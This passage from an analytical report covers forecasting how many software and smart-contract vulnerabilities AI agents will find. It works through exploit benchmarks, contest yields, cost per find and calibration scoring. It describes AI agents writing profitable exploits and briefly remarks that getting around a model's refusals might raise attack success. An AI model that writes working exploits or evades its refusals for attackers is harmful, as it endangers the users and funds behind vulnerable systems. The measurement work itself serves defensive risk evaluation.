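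The first part of the study used 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent had an hour to find a flaw and write an attack that made at least a set profit. To limit the effect of memorised answers, the researchers also reported results for contracts exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The Block's *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says* gives 34 such contracts and 17 successes, but Xiao and colleagues give 19 successes, which matches their percentage.

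The second part started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain between April and October 2025. It included only those that implemented a standard kind of token, had traded in September, had public source code and had at least $1,000 available for trading. This left 2,849 contracts, none with a known flaw.

| | Known exploit | Exploited after model cutoff | No known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
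| Contracts | 405 | 34 | 2,849 |
| Models | ten, pooled | three, pooled | two, each on its own |
| Attempts per contract | up to 8 | up to 8 | 1 |
| Contracts exploited | 207 (51.1%) | 19 (55.9%) | 2 (0.07%) |
| Simulated takings | $550.1 million | up to $4.6 million | $3,694 |

The success rate fell about 800-fold from the second column to the third, but this doesn't mean that the agents got 800 times worse. In the first two groups every contract had a flaw. In the third, a success requires both a flaw and an agent that finds it:

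finds per contract = share of contracts with an exploitable flaw × detection rate

If the agents detected 56% of flaws here too, two finds would imply that three or four of the 2,849 contracts were exploitable. A detection rate of 10% would imply 20, and a rate of 2% would imply 100. As with the unplanted bugs in AIxCC, the number of finds determines only the product of the detection rate and the number of exploitable contracts.

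The detection rate should be lower in the third group for several reasons. Each model had one attempt per contract instead of eight, and the results for known flaws pool several models. The contracts had also been public for up to six months, so attackers may already have found the easiest flaws. For the first group, Xiao and colleagues had removed exploits beyond the agents' abilities, such as those that relied on stolen passwords or keys, and had identified the contract at fault in advance.

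Both models, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, found the same two flaws. A Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total would be 2 × 2 / 2 = 2, which implies that no flaws remain to be found. That estimate is nearly worthless because there were only two finds and the agents are similar. Other people found both flaws independently. One of them rescued the money at risk from the first flaw, and an attacker exploited the second four days after the agents found it.

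The study gives an unusually clear cost. Running GPT-5 once on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The cost per find is

cost per find = cost per scan / finds per scan

which comes to $1,738. The average find earned $1,847 in simulation, so the profit was $109, before anyone's time. On the contracts with known flaws, a model that succeeded half the time with eight attempts at the same price would need only about $20 per success. An evaluator who budgeted from the benchmark would have underestimated the cost of a new find almost 90-fold.

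The 0.07% figure is imprecise, with an interval from 0.02% to 0.26%. It covers one kind of contract on one blockchain, so it is little evidence of the yield in C libraries. Still, almost all of the money went on searching contracts where the agent found nothing, and reports that leave out such searches omit this cost.

In a second study, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) retested agents on EVMBench, a set of 120 flaws from public contests in which human auditors look for mistakes in smart contracts. The best of 26 combinations of model and software detected 47.5%. On 22 real incidents that took place after every model's release, the best detected 65%, but five agents failed in all 110 attempts to carry out a profitable attack.

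Xiao and colleagues' best model, Opus 4.5, exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts. The two studies used different incidents, but differences in the help agents received may explain much of the gap. Xiao and colleagues gave their agents details such as token balances, along with a tool for finding profitable trades and a million units of simulated currency. In the other study, agents had to fetch the contract's data and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. They succeeded in none of 22 incidents, which by the rule of three is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 14%.

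### Later finds in the contest's own projects

Some recent finds are in projects used in the AIxCC final. The estimate from error seeding was that only three to five unplanted bugs remained undiscovered across all 24 repositories. One of the repositories was a copy of OpenSSL from 1 May 2025, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

AISLE, a company with an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, says it discovered all 12 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced on 27 January 2026. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's count of 15 in two releases since the autumn of 2025. OpenSSL is old code, so most of them were probably already in the contest copy. If even six were, OpenSSL alone had more than the number predicted for all 24 repositories.

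Automated systems have found more bugs in the other contest projects. FuzzingBrain reported three in PDFBox after the contest, all since fixed, and Anthropic's dashboard lists seven public CVEs in Wireshark. Some of these bugs may be in code written after the contest, but it would be surprising if none were in older code.

AISLE also says that it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities catalogued for 2025. That 93% covers only bugs that somebody found and reported, so AISLE's detection rate could be far lower. FuzzingBrain later found a minor memory flaw that had been in OpenSSL for 25 years, which AISLE had either missed or not considered a vulnerability.

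FuzzingBrain exposed that old flaw when it repaired a faulty harness, so the flaw isn't evidence against the error-seeding estimate if the estimate covers only bugs the contest's harnesses could reach. The team checked 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses and proposed 53 fixes, and it counts 45 of them as verified or merged.

### Better models or better systems

Forecasters also need to know whether the recent finds come from the contest's methods or from better language models, because the two may improve at different rates. The clearest evidence that better models are responsible comes from the smart-contract studies. Xiao and colleagues gave all their models the same basic agent and tools. Within a year, success on contracts exploited after the cutoff rose from 2% to 55.9%, although the later figure pools three models. The value taken rose even faster, but two contracts account for 92% of it, so the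 success rate is the safer measure.

Peng and colleagues compared models and scaffolds, which are the software that lets a model read files and run commands. With the same model, an open-source scaffold beat the AI companies' scaffolds in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points. Moving from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised detection from 16.7% to at least 35.0%. The Gemini 3 Pro result comes from EVMBench's developers, but both groups used the same tasks and grading method.

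These scaffolds are general coding tools, so the comparison doesn't show what a fuzzing system like Atlantis adds. OSS-CRS includes an ordinary fuzzer as a baseline, but Chin and colleagues don't report how many of the 10 bugs it would have found. A day of fuzzing alone may have been enough to find some of them, especially in the projects that had just joined OSS-Fuzz.

FuzzingBrain's Chromium run is better evidence for improvements in the system itself. The team attributes its results to a new way of writing and checking harnesses, which let it test code that existing harnesses didn't reach. But a language model wrote the harnesses, and an older model might have written worse ones.

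The big jumps in browser fixes are harder to interpret. Firefox's rise from 22 to 271 fixes coincided with a new model, but Mozilla may also have searched more code or become better at using such tools. Google introduced both a new agent and newer models for Chrome.

Separating the two effects would require running Atlantis and a simple agent on the same projects and the same budget, each with a 2025 model and a 2026 model. OSS-CRS makes this fairly easy because users can change the model and the spending cap in a configuration file. Chin and colleagues are developing a benchmark for comparing whole systems, and running each system with both an old and a new model would supply the missing figures.

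## Turning a contest score into a forecast and checking it

Forecasters and risk evaluators have turned security scores into claims about real systems by extending a trend, reusing contest bugs as a test, or asking experts what a score implies. All of them must assume something about how results on prepared problems carry over to real code, and some state that assumption more openly than others.

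### Extending the rise from 37% to 86%

The simplest forecast continues the trend between AIxCC's semifinal and final. A straight line rises by 48 percentage points a year, so within four months of the final it would pass 100%, which is too high to be possible.

A logistic curve avoids this by using odds. The systems found 22 planted bugs and missed 37 in the semifinal, then found 54 and missed 9 in the final, so the odds of finding a bug rose tenfold, from 0.6 to 6. Another tenfold rise would make them 60 to 1 in 2026, a 98% chance of finding each bug. But a logistic curve can pass through any two points, so the fit is no evidence that the curve is right, and the 2025 final was the contest's last round, so there will be no third score to test it against. The result also depends on the disputed count of planted bugs in the final. With the original count of 70 instead of 63, the same method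 gives 95%, which triples the predicted share of missed bugs.

The two rounds also had different rules. According to Zhang and colleagues, teams in the semifinal had to do a lot of engineering to adapt their systems to each repository, and the final reduced this work by using the OSS-Fuzz format throughout. DARPA reports that the systems repaired 25% of the planted bugs in the semifinal and 68% in the final. Some of that rise came from a change in scoring. A semifinal team could earn credit for a repair only if it had also proved the bug, while the final tested repairs against every team's proofs.

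For unplanted bugs, there is hardly any trend to extrapolate. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists one such find in the semifinal's five repositories and 18 in the final, or 0.2 and 0.75 per repository. With only one find, the true semifinal rate could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 1.1 per repository (a 95% interval), so the two rounds don't establish that the yield went up.

### Reusing contest bugs to rate models

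Evaluators can also test new models on bugs from a contest. In *AI Cyber Risk Benchmark*, Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks (2024) did this with the semifinal's version of nginx, a web server. They gave six language models the source file containing a planted bug, the code of the harness that reaches it, and the name of the sanitizer error to trigger. They had already repaired the other planted bugs to keep them from interfering with the test. Each model had up to eight attempts to write an input that triggered the error, and it received the result of each failed attempt.

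OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with a published success rate of 64.71%, or 11 of 17. But the project has only 14 planted bugs, which are numbered up to 17 with three numbers unused. The correct rate is 11 of 14, or 79%, with a 95% interval of 52% to 92%. A later version of the paper, renamed *HonestCyberEval*, gives the same model 13 of 14, or 93%, with up to 15 attempts. A forecaster who compared the two published rates would see a 28-point rise for the same model.

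None of these figures is a detection rate, because the models didn't have to search. The chance of finding a bug unaided is roughly

chance of looking in the right place × chance of triggering the bug once there

and the benchmark measures only the second part. If a system triggers 93% of the bugs it is shown but looks closely at the right file for only one bug in ten, it will find about 9% of them.

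Comparing costs also gives a rough idea of how much the help is worth. o1-preview's runs cost about $2.80 per success, while the AIxCC final cost about $5,000 per distinct bug. The larger figure includes patching and duplicated effort by seven systems, but most of the difference is probably the cost of searching for the bugs.

The score may also understate the risk from attackers. On one bug, o1-preview refused to help after some failed attempts, and the benchmark counted this as a failure. An attacker who got around the refusals might do better.

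The benchmark will also become less useful over time. Ristea and colleagues chose nginx partly because its planted bugs were too new to be in the models' training data. But the organisers had published the bugs and their solutions, so newer models may have been trained on them. The latest version includes no model released after February 2025, so it has no estimate for current systems.

### A judged discount for easier problems

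A forecaster can accept that contest problems are easier than real ones and reduce the score by a fixed amount. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) does this for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. It starts from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional capture-the-flag contests. The fastest human team on each problem took between 2 minutes and 25 hours to solve it.

Dean wants to estimate what he calls a hacking horizon. A system has a horizon of five hours if it can solve half of the real hacking tasks that take a top team of five people five hours. He gets there from Cybench in three steps:

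1. He fits a logistic curve to Cybench scores to predict when the best system will solve every problem.
2. He treats solving all contest problems of a given length as equivalent to solving half of the real tasks of that length, because contest problems are better specified.
3. He divides the length by five. Contest organisers choose problems that have a solution, while a team with a real task might have to try about five approaches before one works.

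A perfect score on problems that take up to 25 hours therefore becomes a horizon of five hours. For the leading US company in the scenario, the forecasts are:

| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours |
| August 2027 | no longer useful | 400 hours |
| December 2027 | no longer useful | 200,000 hours |

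Dean helpfully states his discount, which plays the same role as the transfer ratio. But he bases the factor of five on an argument about how people work, not on measurements. A factor of 2 would put the December 2026 horizon at 12.5 hours, and a factor of 20 would put it at 75 minutes. A fixed factor also can't account for differences between targets, such as the age of the code.

Dean can't use the Cybench score to forecast beyond the point where it reaches 100%, so he extends the horizon using the scenario's assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research. No hacking test therefore supports the 40,000-fold rise during 2027, which depends on a separate forecast.

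His numbers are also hard to check because they are for a company's best unreleased model, working at no more than the cost of human experts, and outsiders rarely see such results.

### Asking experts what a score implies

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked security experts to convert benchmark results into risk estimates. In their scenario, criminals break into a large company through deceptive emails, install malicious software, and steal data or money. The scenario has six steps, but the pilot study covers only the one in which the criminals develop and install the software.

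Professional forecasters in another study had estimated a 25% chance of success at this step without AI. The experts then looked at five Cybench problems that had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each problem, they estimated the chance of success if it were the hardest one the criminals' language model could solve. They had 15 minutes per problem, including time to discuss one another's estimates and revise their own.

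The average estimates were 30% to 35% with models of that time and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench. If the other steps stay the same, the chance that the whole attack succeeds changes in proportion, so it would rise by 20% to 40% with the models of that time and by 60% to 160% with the stronger model.

These figures come from very few people. Of 20 invited experts, seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two participants' answers because they had misunderstood the question. The rest disagreed widely. Averaging their estimates gives a usable number, but there is no record of past attacks to show whether the experts tend to guess too high or too low. The experts also had to link solving contest problems, such as one about a web firewall, to writing malicious software, and the two are only loosely related.

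Later work puts such estimates into Bayesian networks, which link events to their causes and give each event's probability for every combination of those causes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers several attack scenarios, uses scores on Cybench and BountyBench as inputs, and compares estimates from people and language models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes similar networks for deciding how much risk is acceptable. A network makes every assumption visible and carries the uncertainty through to the final result, but it doesn't improve the estimates used as inputs.

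Murray and colleagues hope that direct measurements will replace some of the experts' guesses, such as those about the discovery of zero-days. A forecast of yield could replace the guess for that step. If a criminal group's search is forecast to find λ usable bugs on average, and finds are independent, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−λ).

### Release decisions and field trials

AI developers face a similar problem when they decide whether a model is safe to release. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) says these decisions increasingly rely on cyber benchmarks, even though models may have seen the published flaws and fixes. The researchers instead tested models in five nonpublic software environments. They had reported some of the vulnerabilities privately, and those were still unfixed.

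The models were better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them in two of the five environments, and worse in the other three. After a defence blocked the first exploit, another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (18%). These intervals are not independent, so the true rate could be quite different. Still, the results suggest that a score on one kind of task is a weak basis for judging whether a release would help attackers more than defenders.

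Nonpublic tests reduce the risk that models have memorised the answers, but five environments are a small sample, and outsiders can't repeat tests on software they can't see. A judgement that a model "could" help attackers is also hard to score. If the developer restricts access and no attack follows, the model may have been harmless or the restriction may have worked.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) scores agents against a list of known flaws and adds a field trial, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on the list. In the main experiment, agents searched an older version of the Windows kernel and its drivers in compiled form. They found 58 of 228 vulnerabilities (25%) that Microsoft had since fixed. The researchers also ran every finding on the September 2026 version, which was nine months newer. Over two experiments, 146 distinct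 findings still crashed the newer version, and the researchers counted these as zero-days.

Each figure makes up for a weakness in the other. The 25% has a known denominator but covers only flaws that somebody else also found. The 146 includes flaws nobody had fixed, but it has no denominator and counts crashes that meet the researchers' own criteria rather than vulnerabilities Microsoft has accepted.

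### A forecast for 20 repositories

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how many unplanted bugs one AIxCC system will find in 20 new open-source repositories. The number of unplanted bugs found per repository in the contest is a good starting point because it reflects how many bugs were present and how hard they were to find. The seven systems together found 25 unplanted bugs in 24 repositories, or 1.04 per repository. If the new repositories are similar, the same seven systems together should find about 20.8 bugs in them.

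The simplest model of chance variation, the Poisson distribution, gives a 90% interval of 14 to 29. It assumes that every repository has the same expected number of finds, in which case 8 or 9 of the contest's 24 scored repositories should have had none. But the 25 bugs came from only 10 projects, so 14 repositories had none if all 10 projects are among the scored 24.

A gamma–Poisson model allows for this by giving each repository its own expected number of finds, drawn from a gamma distribution. The distribution has a shape parameter, r, and a lower r means that the finds cluster in fewer repositories. The chance of no finds in a repository with a mean of μ is

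P(0) = (r / (r + μ))^r

With μ = 1.04, a shape of 0.45 makes this 58%, which matches 14 of 24.

For a total with a mean of m, the variance is

variance = m + v × m²

where v measures uncertainty about the expected number itself. It is the square of the standard deviation divided by the mean. Two things contribute to it here. The new list may happen to include more or fewer buggy projects than usual, which contributes 1/(20 × 0.45), or 0.11. The average of 1.04 is itself an estimate from only 24 repositories, which contributes about 0.13. Independent contributions combine as

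1 + v = (1 + v₁) × (1 + v₂) × …

so v is about 0.26. The interval widens to between 6 and 43 finds, even before any adjustment for different conditions.

The forecaster then has to adjust for running one system instead of seven. The six systems other than Lacrosse's found an average of 8 of the 25 bugs each, so she multiplies by 0.32. Their totals ranged from 6 to 10, which adds a v of about 0.04 if she doesn't know which system she will get.

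The contest also supplied harnesses. Suppose 10 of the 20 new repositories have none, so the system has to write its own. There is no contest rate for this case. If the system did half as well on those repositories, the total would fall by a quarter. It might find nothing there, which would halve the total, or do just as well as elsewhere. A multiplier of 0.75 with a v of 0.04 roughly covers that range. Code without harnesses may also have been tested less and contain more easy bugs, in which case the multiplier is too low.

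Budget is harder to adjust for. The same six teams spent an average of about $58,000 each, or $2,400 per repository. Suppose the new search has a tenth of that, $240 per repository. In CyberGym-E2E, Opus 4.5's success rate fell by nearly half under a $10 spending cap, while Atlantis did no worse per repository in its much cheaper trial after the contest. A multiplier of 0.5 is a guess between the two, so its uncertainty should be large. A standard deviation half as large as the multiplier adds a v of 0.25.

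| Forecast | Multiplier | Total v | Expected finds | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven systems, identical repositories | none | 0 | 20.8 | 14 to 29 |
| Seven systems, varied repositories | none | 0.26 | 20.8 | 6 to 43 |
| One system | 0.32 | 0.31 | 6.7 | 1 to 15 |
| Half the repositories without harnesses | 0.75 | 0.36 | 5.0 | 0 to 12 |
| A tenth of the budget | 0.5 | 0.70 | 2.5 | 0 to 8 |

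The last interval spans fewer bugs than the first, but it is much wider relative to the expected number. Its upper end is 3.2 times the expected number, compared with 1.4 times in the first row. Part of the extra relative width comes from the smaller count, since small counts vary more in proportion. The rest comes from the adjustments, and the two largest are partly or wholly guesses.

The same model gives a 76% chance that the system finds at least one bug in the 20 repositories. This is more useful than the interval for someone who needs only one bug.

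The forecast is for a system that uses 2025 language models. A forecast for a newer model needs another multiplier, which can't be estimated from the contest. Suppose a better model triples the expected number of finds, with a standard deviation of about 70% of that. The mean rises to 7.5, and the interval runs from 0 to about 27. For a current system, uncertainty about the model would matter more than everything measured in the contest.

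### Starting from 86% instead

Forecasting from the headline detection rate requires two numbers that the contest didn't measure. The forecaster has to estimate how many unplanted bugs the new repositories contain and then apply a transfer ratio.

Suppose she first replaces the pooled 86% with 40%, a typical rate for a single system. She thinks that each repository could contain anywhere from 2 to 50 unplanted bugs within the contest's rules, or 40 to 1,000 in total. With the working range of 0.1 to 0.8 for the transfer ratio, the extremes are

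40 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.6 and 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 320

before any adjustment for harnesses or budget. The forecast from yield gave 1 to 15 at the same stage. Multiplying the extremes exaggerates the range somewhat, because the true values probably don't all lie at the same end. Even so, an interval of this kind is far too wide for planning.

If she skips both corrections and uses 86% with a mid-range guess of 10 bugs per repository, she will predict 172 finds, more than 25 times the 6.7 expected from one system's yield. She could avoid the error by checking the same formula on the contest's own repositories, where it would predict about 206 unplanted finds instead of 25.

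The detection rate is still useful when the new code clearly differs from the contest code. A yield from old, well-tested libraries won't apply to a company's new product, but a forecaster can combine a detection rate and a transfer ratio with whatever the company knows about its own bugs. If past reviews have found about 30 flaws in each similar product, for example, she can use 30 as a rough minimum for the number present.

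### An early test of the method

The Atlantis trial on eight projects gives a rough, retrospective check of the forecast from yield. Atlantis found 10 unplanted bugs in the contest's 24 repositories. At that rate, it would find about 3.3 in eight similar ones. The gamma–Poisson model gives a 90% interval of 0 to 9, which does not adjust for the trial's smaller budget.

The trial produced 10 previously unknown bugs, of which maintainers had confirmed four when the paper appeared. It is fairer to compare the forecast with all 10, because the 25 bugs behind the original rate were reproducible ones, whether or not maintainers had accepted them. Ten is just outside the interval, and under the model a count that high had only about a 4% or 5% chance. The forecast was almost exactly right if only the four confirmed bugs count.

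A forecaster therefore has to say in advance what will count as a find. She should also set the repositories, versions, budget and number of runs beforehand, because otherwise projects with no finds may drop out of the count. For this reason, Team Atlanta's later total of 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, which OpenSSF published, can't test the forecast.

The forecast also needs a deadline for confirmation and a rule for reports still unconfirmed by then, as six of the trial's ten were. A forecaster could forecast both the number of reproducible crashes after one month and the number of accepted vulnerabilities after a year.

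These requirements also apply to questions on public forecasting platforms. "Will an AI system find a serious zero-day this year?" resolves yes if any system finds one anywhere, no matter how much code people search. To test the inference from contest scores, a question has to name the system and the code, and its resolution has to include the searches that find nothing.

### Scoring the forecast

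For yes-or-no events, forecasters often use the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the forecaster gives a 76% chance that the system will find at least one vulnerability in the 20 repositories. If it does, her score is 0.24², or 0.06. If it doesn't, her score is 0.76², or 0.58. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

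One outcome is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, so she should make a separate forecast for each repository. In the AIxCC final, the seven systems found unplanted bugs in 10 of 24 repositories, or 42%. If she gave every new repository a 42% chance and the overall rate held, she would score about 0.24. She would be perfectly calibrated but barely better than someone who always said 50%. To do better, she has to judge which repositories are more likely to yield a bug. If she correctly gave eight of 20 new repositories an 80% chance and the other twelve 15%, her expected score would be 0.14. Language, age and past fuzzing are the obvious things to use. For example, the contest's unplanted finds were far denser in Java than in C.

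For counts, the basic check is coverage. About 90% of her 90% intervals should contain the result, or 18 out of 20. If only 15 did, she would have reason to suspect that her intervals are too narrow, because a well-calibrated forecaster would get 15 or fewer only about 4% of the time.

That calculation assumes the forecasts are independent, but they aren't. If she uses the same transfer ratio or budget multiplier for all 20 and it is wrong, many of the intervals will miss together. Forecasts for several systems on several kinds of code would be a better test than 20 forecasts for one system.

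Coverage alone also rewards very wide intervals. An interval of 0 to 1,000 finds will nearly always contain the result, but it is too wide to be useful. The interval score corrects this by penalizing both width and misses. For a 90% interval, it equals the width plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside.

| Interval | Score if the system finds 5 | Score if it finds 10 |
|---|---|---|
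| 0 to 8 | 8 | 8 + 20 × 2 = 48 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 100 |

A lower score is again better, so the narrow interval does better in both cases, even though the second result falls outside it. It would do worse than the wider interval if the system found 13 or more.

### Forecasts of published vulnerabilities

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecasts how many CVEs will be published each year, which may look like a ready-made test for a much smaller forecast based on contest scores. FIRST now expects about 66,000 CVEs in 2026, well above its original projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The article attributes most of the increase to AI tools that search for flaws.

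This total is easy to check at the end of the year, but it measures reporting. Part of the rise comes from organisations that expanded their cataloguing and added old records, and part comes from having more software to search. Help Net Security notes that a temporary fall in the count often means the people who process reports are on holiday or ill. Flaws in short-lived, AI-generated programs may never receive a CVE.

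FIRST's prediction of 66,000 could therefore be exactly right, and we still wouldn't know the detection rates. If AI tools found twice as many bugs but maintainers could process no more reports than before, the published total would hardly change. A forecaster can use the prediction to estimate the patching workload, which is roughly its purpose. That workload also depends on severity, and the share of CVEs that need urgent action has stayed small and steady this year.

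### What a surprise does to the transfer ratio

When a forecast misses, the forecaster has to decide which assumption to change. The Atlantis trial, for example, had 10 finds in eight projects, three times the contest's rate of 10 in 24. Combining the two gives 20 in 32, or 0.63 per repository, which is 50% higher than the contest rate. This smaller increase is appropriate because eight projects are a small sample and some of them had only just joined OSS-Fuzz.

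The higher yield could mean that the transfer ratio is higher, that the eight projects contain more bugs, or both. Yield depends on the product of the transfer ratio and the number of bugs, so the forecaster should revise each estimate according to how uncertain it was beforehand. If she was equally unsure about both in relative terms, each should rise by about 22%, since 1.22 × 1.22 is roughly 1.5. A transfer ratio of 0.3 would become 0.37. If she already had a good estimate of the number of bugs, she should change mainly the ratio, raising it to nearly 0.45.

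A test on known flaws is more informative because the number of flaws is fixed. In the Windows experiment, the agents found 58 of 228 (95% interval 20% to 31%). Nobody has published how the same agents do on planted bugs in similar code. If they found 40% of the planted bugs, the transfer ratio for the known flaws would be 0.64, with a range of about 0.5 to 0.8. If they found 80%, it would be 0.32, with a range of about 0.25 to 0.4.

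Either result would rule out much of the working range of 0.1 to 0.8. Both ranges should be somewhat wider, because the flaws come from a limited number of Windows components and aren't independent. The ratio for all the flaws in that code is probably lower, since known flaws tend to be easier to find. But planting a hundred bugs in the same components and running the same agents again would be a small addition to the original experiment, and would replace the most uncertain number in the forecast with a measured one.
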